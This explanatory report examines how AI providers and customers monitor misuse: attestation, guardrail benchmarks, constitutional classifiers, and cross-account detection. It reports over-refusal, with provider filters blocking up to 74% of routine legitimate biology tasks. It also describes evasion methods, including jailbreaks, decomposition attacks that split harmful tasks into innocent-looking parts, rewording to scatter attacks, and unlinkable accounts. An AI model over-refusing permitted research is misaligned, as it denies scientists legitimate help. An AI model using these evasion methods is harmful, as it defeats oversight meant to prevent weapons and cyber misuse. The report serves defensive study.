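Gogia thinks verification is the hard part of Private Safety Processing, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. The bank has to trust that OpenAI's software sends back only a category and a severity, and OpenAI has to trust that the bank hasn't tampered with the record. Secure hardware could reduce how much each has to trust the other.

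Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then uses a key that the manufacturer built in to sign the hash and a random number that the checker has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

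The bank could release its decryption key only to hardware that proves it is running the approved detection program. The program would read the stored prompts and send OpenAI alerts chosen from a fixed list. The same proof would show OpenAI that the bank hadn't replaced the program with one that never finds anything.

A fixed list also limits how much a dishonest program could leak. Eight categories and four levels of severity allow 32 possible alerts, so each alert can carry at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, less than a single typed character normally takes up. The program could still leak more by sending many alerts or by timing them in a pattern, so the bank would also need to limit how often the program could send them.

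Providers won't want to publish their detection rules, because attackers would study them. But the bank can't learn what a secret program does from its hash. An independent auditor could read the code and vouch for the program with that hash. Alternatively, the provider could put the secret classifier inside a small public program that controls everything the classifier can send out. The bank would then need to inspect only the public program.

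Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it received every prompt. For that, the provider could keep a running hash as it answers requests:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the latest prompt and answer, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the function that combines them into a new one. The provider stores only the latest hash. Later, the detection program recalculates the chain from the bank's records, and if anyone has removed or changed one, the result won't match the stored hash. The provider learns that there is a problem but can't recover the missing text. Each record should include a secret random value so that no one can test guesses at a short prompt against the hash.

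Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned attestation when it announced its system, but OpenAI is working on the idea. Sai Deep Tetali leads its Private Stack team, which builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* argues that encryption, secure hardware and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that they offer stronger guarantees than a written policy. It calls this an open area of exploration, with unsolved challenges that include appeals, incidents and software updates. It does not show that a deployed system catches misuse.

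The privacy half of the problem is further along. The Cloud Security Alliance has published an introduction to OpenPCC, a standard for running AI models that hides prompts and answers from everyone involved in serving them, and which has a full open-source implementation. OpenPCC also hides users' identities, including clues from payments and the timing of requests, and forbids storing prompts. These features would prevent offline monitoring because there would be no record to search and no account linking one request to the next. A split design has to use similar hardware but provide less privacy, which customers would have to accept.

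The bank also has to place some trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever can physically reach the machine, which is usually the cloud host. A customer that already keeps its files with AWS may not mind this much, but a government that distrusts foreign cloud companies might.

Software updates could be the most awkward problem in practice. Each time the provider updates its detector to recognise a new jailbreak, the program's hash changes, and the bank has to decide whether to approve the new version. If its security team takes two weeks to check, attackers can use the jailbreak during that time. Approving every update automatically would avoid the delay, but the bank would again have to trust the provider.

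## Whether configurable filters recognise catastrophic requests

The split designs from OpenAI and Anthropic use the provider's own detector, but a customer that monitors alone has to rely on filters it can buy or configure. The case for leaving monitoring to customers therefore depends partly on whether those filters catch requests for help with weapons and large cyberattacks. In independent tests from 2025 and 2026, some filters caught nearly every blunt request of this kind, while others missed half or more. Hardly anyone has tested them on the carefully worded requests an expert might send.

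### Blunt questions about weapons and hacking

The broadest recent comparison is *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Its test set has 100 harmful prompts for each of 11 categories, plus 300 harmless ones. The categories include CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and cyber (malware, exploits and break-ins). The table gives results for eight of the 24 systems that checked these prompts.

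| Filter | CBRN prompts caught | Cyber prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety (text analysis) | 51% | 7% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | 98% | 92% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's free moderation service | 88% | 90% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 77% | 86% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma (2B), from Google | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97% | 99% | 0% |
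| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B), from IBM | 99% | 98% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 100% | 99% | 0% |

Azure's figures come from a single run, while the others are averages of five. With 100 prompts per category, its true CBRN rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%, but its cyber rate would be very low even at the top of its range. The service caught 90% of hate speech and self-harm prompts and 93% of sexual ones, which Microsoft designed it to catch, but none of its four harm categories covers hacking.

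In an earlier test, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 19 guardrails on cybersecurity prompts for *Poly-Guard*. Azure's service caught 1.8% of the unsafe prompts, and Bedrock Guardrails caught 79.7%. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, so they may have a commercial interest in the results, but their Azure result is similar to that of Waibl and colleagues.

Kang and colleagues also rewrote unsafe examples as safe ones on the same subject, which makes false positives more likely. Bedrock's scores imply that roughly a fifth of its flags on cyber prompts were wrong, compared with about 70% of its flags on prompts based on the EU AI Act. It caught only 27% of the unsafe prompts in the EU AI Act group. AWS has had more than a year since then to update its filters, so the current figures may differ.

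There is no comparable figure for Bedrock on biological and chemical requests. Waibl and colleagues didn't test Bedrock, and *Poly-Guard* covers eight fields, such as finance, law and cybersecurity, but not biology or chemistry. A bank that chooses Bedrock Guardrails partly to stop weapons requests therefore has no independent evidence from these studies that it will. Neither study tested Google's Model Armor.

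### Changes between 2025 and 2026

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested filters on about 30 harmful prompts per category. LLM Guard, an open-source filter, caught none of the CBRN prompts, and Lakera's product caught 63%. NVIDIA's NeMo caught all of them but also wrongly flagged about 19% of harmless prompts.

Lakera's detection rate rose from 63% to 98% in a year, but its false positive rate also rose, from 10% to 20%, and the two tests used different prompts. The higher detection rate may not mean the filter improved, because any filter can catch more by flagging more. Few companies would accept one that blocks a fifth of ordinary questions.

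In 2025, customers could do better by asking a general-purpose model whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught every CBRN prompt and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless ones. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse requires the broad understanding of a large model. They also found that models often answered questions they had classified as harmful, in up to 30% of cases for Claude 3.7, so a separate check could help even when the same model both checked and answered the prompt.

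By 2026, the best specialised classifiers had caught up with general models on direct requests, and specialised classifiers typically ran about five times faster. A general model's accuracy can also depend on its instructions. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a one-line question with a longer instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, but GPT-5.2's fell.

Specialised classifiers' results also depend on their settings. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt safe, unsafe or controversial. It caught 95% of all harmful prompts when the testers counted "controversial" as harmful, as the table above does, and 82% when they didn't. A customer who chose this classifier for its score in the table but ignored the controversial label would get a noticeably weaker filter.

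### Why the scores are flattering

Weapons requests were among the easiest to detect in the 2026 test. The average system caught 90% of CBRN prompts and 86% of cyber prompts, compared with 73% of hate speech. This is probably because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline material. One of their CBRN prompts asks how to create a deadly biological weapon from microorganisms, wording that someone with laboratory training would be unlikely to use.

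The published example of a cyber prompt is about spying on someone through a smart home camera, which is a crime but far less serious than an attack on a power grid. A filter could score 99% on such prompts and still have trouble distinguishing an attacker's request from a security engineer's.

The false positive rates make the filters look better than they are, for a similar reason. The harmless prompts are everyday requests on varied subjects, which hardly any filter should mistake for weapons development. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same filter would block a toxicologist or a vaccine researcher.

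The prompts were also direct, but a determined misuser would try to get around the filter. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their requests until one gets through, can defeat many published filters. Kang and colleagues found all 19 filters in their study vulnerable.

Vendors' own comparisons deserve more caution than any of these tests. Waibl and colleagues point out that the *AI Guardrails Index* comes from a guardrail vendor whose own products top most of the categories.

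AWS advises customers choosing a model to test it on data that resembles their own work, since published benchmarks can only help them shortlist models. Such testing is also useful for filters, but mainly for finding false positives. A bank, for example, has plenty of ordinary prompts to test but probably no examples of an employee planning a biological attack.

### Tests that biologists wrote

Researchers have harder biological tests, but they have mostly used them on models and providers' safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed one such test, BioTIER. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it contains 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless scientific questions that it should answer. Of the high-risk requests, 249 concern catastrophic harm and 149 legitimate research that someone could exploit.

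*BioTIER* (2026) reports that all 52 models refused ten times out of ten on only four of the high-risk prompts. Some of those models were presumably much weaker than others, but the result suggests that customers can't rely on a model's own refusals to make up for a poor filter.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks closer to real laboratory work. A team of 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that hid a biological hazard. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and only someone who examines the sequence can tell that the protein is a toxin. One routine task names a snake toxin but resembles antivenom research.

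The researchers gave these tasks to AI agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, in 16 configurations. Refusals by the agents and blocks by the providers' filters stopped between 7% and 74% of the routine, legitimate research tasks, depending on the configuration, and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly every configuration stopped a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models were the strictest on both.

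Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model refused only 4%. Configurations that stopped more routine tasks also stopped more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology.

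The test was deliberately hard for filters that react to words, because the routine tasks contain many alarming terms and the hazardous ones avoid them. The paper doesn't claim that every routine task is safe to answer for an anonymous user. Still, the results undermine the idea that providers have solved this problem and customers need only copy them.

Hidden hazards would probably be at least as difficult for a customer's filter to detect. The filter might not check the attached file, since customers can exclude documents, and a general text classifier has no obvious way to recognise a toxin from its sequence. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught slightly more hazards when the researchers asked them to judge whether a task was safe, but providers' filters blocked so many cases that the difference is uncertain.

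### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic introduced its specialised defence in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains classifiers on those examples. The published results are based on rules about CBRN weapons, so they don't show how well the method works against cyberattacks.

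*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that is much cheaper to run than the first version, which refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computing costs by 23%. The researchers all work at Anthropic, so these are the vendor's own figures, although the company says that government testers in Britain and the United States have attacked various versions.

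The first of the new system's two stages is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the guarded model computes internally as it writes each token (a word or part of a word). Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

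If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

It blocks the exchange if the result is too high. Both stages evaluate the answer together with the prompt, which helps catch harmful answers that seem harmless on their own.

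Anthropic paid people to attack each version using eight forbidden questions. It recorded a serious vulnerability when one method got useful answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
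| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found no method that worked on all eight questions. At the earlier design's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious vulnerabilities. They found one, which is encouraging but could partly be luck. The reduction in computation is much more certain. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme eventually found methods that worked on all the questions against the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

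The refusal rate for the last system comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. It doesn't contradict the high refusal rates in biology research, because the figures cover different models and most people who use Claude aren't asking about pathogens. A filter could refuse one request in 2,000 overall and still block most requests from a virology laboratory. Anthropic also found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific questions than its other classifiers did.

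Nobody has published a test that runs these classifiers and customers' guardrails on the same prompts. Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's system because the company doesn't offer it as a separate product. That system has withstood far more expert attack than any customer guardrail in these studies, but nobody can yet quantify the difference.

### Why a customer can't easily build the same thing

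Computing cost isn't the main obstacle. Checking 1,000 short prompts with Qwen3Guard on a rented processor costs about $0.13 if they are checked one at a time, and less than a cent in large batches. A company with 2 million such prompts a day would pay roughly $260 a day to check them individually, or $8 in batches.

The probe has a more basic problem, because it needs the guarded model's internal activations and a bank that calls Claude or GPT over the internet receives only the finished text. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could build a probe, but would still need data to train and test it.

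Good test material about biological weapons is itself hazardous. Wintermute and colleagues published only two example tasks and restricted access to the rest. Someone also has to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. Waibl and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of the harmful answers in their test because they lacked the expertise, as most banks would. A drug company might have the right scientists, but it may not want them collecting detailed weapons questions on its servers.

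Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. As a rule of thumb, if a filter flags none of n harmless prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 3/n. Showing that a filter wrongly flags less than 0.05% of requests would therefore take about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single flag. A large company could collect that many, but someone would have to check that they were harmless. Anthropic, by comparison, can use a month of traffic from all its customers.

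Finally, the customer would have to pay its own testers to attack the filter, as Anthropic does through its bounty programme.

Most customers don't have to build such a system, because Anthropic's classifiers also cover models served through AWS and Google Cloud, even under zero data retention (ZDR). The customer's filter is then an additional check, and even a weaker filter can be useful if it catches some requests that the provider's classifier misses.

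Some private deployments don't have the provider's classifiers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from them, and that a few hundred users elsewhere had exemptions. Its Claude Gov service on AWS's secret and top-secret networks doesn't require them. Less capable models, such as Haiku 4.5, had only the basic safeguards. Anthropic relies on vetting for the exempted users, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions in large organisations to individuals rather than to everyone. In these deployments, the customer's own filter may be the only one that checks a scientist's question as it arrives. That filter would need to be particularly good at distinguishing honest research from misuse, a task that published tests of guardrails mostly leave out.

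### One true alarm in about 2,800

Even a good filter can produce far more alarms than anyone can read. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the staff and users of a very large customer send 2 million requests a day and that 4 of them are dangerous. The customer's filter catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The share of flags that are genuine is:

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

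Here p is the share of requests that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous requests that the filter flags, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. On an average day, the filter flags 3.6 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 2,800 is correct.

If a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag, reviewing the day's flags takes 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. A team of four could review fewer than 1,000 of them. If the team picked flags at random, it would find a dangerous request about once every three days and miss more than nine in ten of those the filter had caught.

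Reducing false positives would help the reviewers much more than catching more of the dangerous requests. Even if a filter caught all four, only about one flag in 2,500 would be genuine. For one flag in ten to be genuine, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 62,000, a rate far too low for any of the tests above to measure.

The customer could raise the threshold so that the filter flags only the clearest cases. Suppose this cuts false positives to 0.05% but also cuts detection to 60%. The team would then have about 1,000 false alarms a day, which four people could just about manage, but the filter would miss 1.6 dangerous requests a day instead of 0.4. The requests it no longer catches are likely to be the carefully worded ones. This trade-off would be easy to accept for insults or leaked phone numbers, but it is worrying if a single missed request could contribute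 to a mass attack.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's classifiers. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, they would block about 1,000 of the 2 million requests, nearly all of them presumably harmless. If they caught 90% of the dangerous requests, about one refusal in 280 would be correct. This is tolerable because the system blocks the answer immediately and nobody has to read each case. A customer's filter can also block automatically, but at a refusal rate of 0.5% it would refuse 10,000 legitimate requests a day. If most of them came from a few laboratories, their scientists would soon ask for a weaker filter.

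A second check can help more than a new threshold. If another filter checked only the flagged requests, with the same error rates and completely independent mistakes, about 50 false alarms and 3.2 genuine ones would remain, so about one flag in 16 would be genuine. Four people could read all the remaining requests in a morning.

Two real filters don't make independent mistakes, since a question about pesticides and nerves could easily mislead both. Anthropic found that its probe and its larger classifier agreed less than two ordinary classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination works well. A customer can't copy the probe but could have its second check use the employee's job and current project, which would clear many honest questions.

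A smaller customer, such as a bank with 50,000 requests a day, would get about 250 false alarms a day at the same rate, few enough for one person to read. But the bank might never receive a dangerous request, and after a year of closing every alert as a mistake, that person may stop reading them carefully. The bank could occasionally slip in test prompts to check both the filter and the reviewer. The blunt prompts a bank could write itself would show that the filter was switched on and that the reviewer was paying attention, but not that either would notice a request from an expert.

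## Whether one customer's records reveal misuse spread over many requests and accounts

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so Anthropic and OpenAI want their software to look for patterns over time. A bank that stores its employees' prompts can look for these patterns in its own traffic, but it can't see what the same people ask through another company's account.

### Why dividing a task works

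In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into smaller requests that each look innocent, then combines the answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into about six parts on average. To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers ran each one on its own through three safety classifiers.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up questions. They generated 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-protected models tend to refuse and weak models tend to get wrong. GPT-5 refused almost all of them when asked directly and got about 1% right. A weak model without safeguards got about 51% right when it broke each question into smaller ones, put those to GPT-5 and combined the answers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the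 score rose from 3% to 46%. Guessing would get some questions right, so the strong model's help accounts for only part of these scores.

The smaller questions were hard to detect one at a time. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on them, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Training the classifier on examples of both attacks raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

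### Reading one user's whole history

Brown and colleagues then had the detector save up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and read them together whenever a new one arrived. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the much smaller Llama Guard. The history seems to help most when the model is capable enough to connect the prompts.

A simpler version that stored only the latest prompts was easy to defeat, because an attacker could send ordinary questions until the suspicious ones dropped off the list. Saving the most suspicious prompts made this harder, but enough ordinary questions still caused many more false positives. The test also assumed that requests from the same user were already linked. A bank can usually link its own staff's requests by making them sign in.

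Newer evidence on AI agents comes from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), which tested 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 transcripts in which a language model played both the agent and its tools. Some versions read only the agent's latest message, and others read the whole conversation so far. Monitors that judged the agent's actions, rather than the content of the conversation, reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks. But the researchers counted how many attacks the monitors caught while allowing them to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is far too many for most companies.

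Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had achieved the attacker's goal. On divided tasks, all the monitors were poor at flagging in that window. A late flag can still help the bank find the employee responsible, but it won't bring back stolen data. Reading everything also takes more computation, because the monitor rereads a growing conversation each time it checks a new message.

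### An illustration with 40 requests

Some invented numbers show what a customer loses by seeing only part of the traffic. Suppose the odds that a user is planning serious misuse start at one in a million, and that each of the user's 40 requests makes misuse 1.5 times likelier. After n requests, the odds are:

odds = 0.000001 × 1.5ⁿ

If one customer has all 40 requests, the odds reach about 11 to 1 in favour of misuse. No single request looks alarming, and misuse doesn't become more likely than not until the 35th. If the user instead sends two requests through each of 20 customers, the odds of misuse based on any one customer's records are about 2 in a million.

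| How the 40 requests are divided | Requests seen together | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One customer that keeps its records | 40 | About 11 to 1 |
| Two customers | 20 | About 1 to 300 |
| Twenty customers | 2 | About 2 in a million |
| One customer that deletes its records nightly, with two requests a day | 2 | About 2 in a million |

The last row shows why a customer gains from keeping records even if it never sees anyone else's traffic. A customer that deletes each day's prompts loses as much evidence as if the user had spread the requests across 20 companies. Keeping records longer doesn't help the 20 customers in the row above, since each would still have only two requests. To detect the misuse in that case, someone would have to see traffic from several of them.

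The example assumes that each request provides independent evidence. Real requests often overlap, and ten follow-up questions about the same document may reveal little more than the first. If the 40 requests provided only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the odds would be about 1 to 300 even with everything in one place. Ordinary requests can also be evidence of innocence. If the user added 40 ordinary requests that each multiplied the odds by 0.9, odds of 11 to 1 would fall to about 1 to 6.

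It also assumes that someone knows which requests belong together. If a provider wrongly combined single requests from 40 honest engineers, the same formula would give odds of 11 to 1 that the requests came from an attacker.

### Detectors that compare accounts

In a later study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built both an attack that used many accounts and a monitor to catch it. The attack combined two models. The weaker one, gpt-oss-120b, couldn't solve any of a set of hard hacking exercises by itself, but it solved 37 to 40% of them when it gave GPT-5.2 agents narrow tasks presented as ordinary engineering. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

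The new monitor first scores each request for suspicion. It then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether to block the latest one. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

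The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
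| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped, but much less than the 40-request example might suggest. Even the ordinary monitor caught more than half the attacks, probably because a long attack usually includes at least one request that looks bad by itself. The new monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic would contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. But both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model might make better use of the combined evidence.

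Six people then spent two months trying to beat the monitor. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several groups, so the researchers changed the monitor to check several related groups at once. To their surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variations of the same trick from different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Extra text within one conversation helped at first but soon stopped helping.

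A large customer could run a monitor like this on its own employees' requests and catch a group of them working together. But if someone had practised a jailbreak at other companies first, the customer would miss those attempts.

### When nobody knows which accounts belong together

A provider sees more accounts than any customer does, but it often can't tell whether two of them belong to the same person. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to give similar embeddings to different parts of the same harmful task, so that their system could link requests without knowing who sent them. The system blocks a new request if its embedding is too close to that of an earlier one, unless the request nearly repeats one already allowed. It caught 77% of harmful tasks split across requests while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, and attackers got fewer than two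 answers on average before the first block. It ran on one server with four graphics processors, so a provider could afford to use it.

TwinGate did much worse four months later in a harder test by a team that included two of its researchers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, collected 91 malicious programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that an attacker would need. TwinGate stopped none of the attacks when set to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, the most a useful defence could block.

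None of the ten policies tested both stayed within the limits and reliably stopped attacks, even though one had an exact list of which request supplied which piece of code. On types of task that were new to the policies, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time against any policy that stayed within the limits, and every time if they could retry once.

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different piece of a program. They could belong to three honest programmers or to one attacker who will assemble the pieces elsewhere, and the provider's records would look the same either way. Sun and colleagues proved that no detector can distinguish these cases using only the requests and the visible account information. They tested artificial traffic, so their results don't show how often real attackers keep their accounts this separate.

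The researchers suggest either looking for evidence outside the prompts, such as payment details, reputation or reliable proof of identity, or making new accounts costly. Customers have an advantage here because they know their users. A bank, for example, can connect its employees' requests much more reliably than OpenAI can connect requests from strangers. OpenAI sees many more accounts but has weaker evidence that any two belong to the same person.

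### What Anthropic and OpenAI leave open

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and the version of Private Safety Processing for zero data retention (ZDR) customers both leave the text in each customer's storage. Both systems can compare one customer's requests over time, so they could catch the employee who sends all 40 requests through the bank. It's less clear that either could catch someone who spreads the requests across 20 companies.

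Anthropic says detection requires storing data so that it can be "correlated across time and accounts." But it doesn't say whether EFS ever compares records from different customers, and the "accounts" could all belong to one company. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the "related interactions" that its software compares can come from different customers.

If the systems treat each customer separately, their alerts won't reveal misuse spread across several customers. OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity only after its software has found a risk, and two requests with odds of 2 in a million wouldn't trigger an alert at any of the 20 companies. The provider would need weaker signals, such as a suspicion score or an embedding for every request. Anthropic already keeps its real-time classifiers' results, but it would need a reason to connect low scores from unrelated companies. Embeddings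 would allow better matches but could reveal what each customer was working on, so a law firm might object to sharing them.

A cloud host that stores the text itself doesn't have this problem. AWS, for example, holds prompts to the Fable models from many Bedrock customers, so it could compare them.

### Campaigns that Anthropic found by linking accounts

The clearest real cases involve distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids other companies from copying Claude this way without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business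 might send such a prompt, but Anthropic received tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It spread its requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds and mixed them with unrelated customers' traffic. Anthropic linked accounts using IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other data about the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their own platforms.

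Most of these clues aren't in the text of the prompts, so the cases support having someone who can see activity across many customers more than they support storing everything those customers type. A provider could keep payment and timing records under ZDR, but it may not have them for customers who use its models through a cloud host.

Later campaigns were even larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Detecting campaigns of this size is poor evidence that a provider would notice a weapons project, which might involve only a few dozen requests.

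Anthropic has also linked separate activities in a case closer to catastrophic misuse, a cyber-espionage campaign that it reported in November 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and split the work into tasks that looked innocent or defensive. Brown and colleagues cite this case because Anthropic recognised the attack by combining evidence from separate agent sessions.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 biology research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had dangerous uses. A bank or laboratory couldn't have done this search with only its own logs.

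Another biology case shows how private access can hinder a provider's monitoring. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and used a ZDR service to hide their prompts. Its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through ZDR partners. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm.

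One account's history is sometimes enough to reveal misuse. Anthropic banned an account that someone had used to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers. The requests for quotes and supplier searches "seem individually mundane," but the same user had also written briefings that openly described how to avoid European trade controls. An honest employer with the same records could probably have caught this too.

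Anthropic can report only the campaigns it found, and it chose the most notable ones. Its reports therefore can't show what share of such campaigns it catches, or how many careful attackers kept their accounts separate. They also don't show that customers would have missed the same activity. Many accounts in the copying campaigns were fake, so no honest customer could check their logs, but in other cases someone had stolen real companies' keys. A fairer comparison would give each of those companies its own part of a known campaign and count how many noticed anything wrong.

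## Stolen keys, malicious insiders and customers who are themselves the misuser

In 2026, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An API key is the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so the criminals' requests to Claude looked like those of a paying customer. Anthropic's September threat report describes this and several similar cases.

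The thieves were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. While using the key, they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a non-profit. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A Russian-speaking criminal stole an AI vendor's keys and used them to keep attacking that vendor. The same person then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

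The keys came from customers, not from Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic doesn't say whether these customers had noticed anything or what first alerted its own staff. Three weeks and a month are both a long time for a thief to keep working, which reflects as poorly on Anthropic's monitoring as on the customers'.

### What the owner of a stolen key can see

Whether a bank can see a thief's requests depends on where it keeps its records. On Bedrock, AWS writes the invocation log for the whole account, so the log includes the thief's calls if the bank has turned it on and the thief uses an endpoint that it covers. If the bank calls Anthropic's or OpenAI's own API instead, its main record may be whatever its assistant saves. A thief who sends requests straight to the provider bypasses the assistant, along with the bank's filters and log, and the bank might first notice the theft on its bill.

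The split designs could have the same gap. If the bank's own software writes the record that the provider later searches, a thief's requests may be missing from it. To close the gap, the provider or cloud host would have to write the record itself, or at least compare the number of stored requests with the number it answered.

Bills reveal only large changes in use. Suppose the bank sends 50,000 requests on a typical day, give or take 5,000. A thief who adds 200 raises the total by 0.4%, which nobody would notice. But if each of the bank's applications has its own key, and the stolen one belongs to a small tool that sends 100 requests a day, the tool's traffic triples. The bank can then cancel that key without shutting down everything else. Separate keys won't catch everyone, since the activist in Anthropic's report blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

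The content of the requests is probably a better clue. A tool that summarises loan files would not normally send questions about a shop's computer network. The bank knows what each tool is for and could block unrelated requests, as long as the filter also applies to requests that bypass the assistant. The provider has to work out what is normal from past use. Anthropic says stolen enterprise credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. However, only the provider can notice one attacker using keys from several customers, and it can warn them all.

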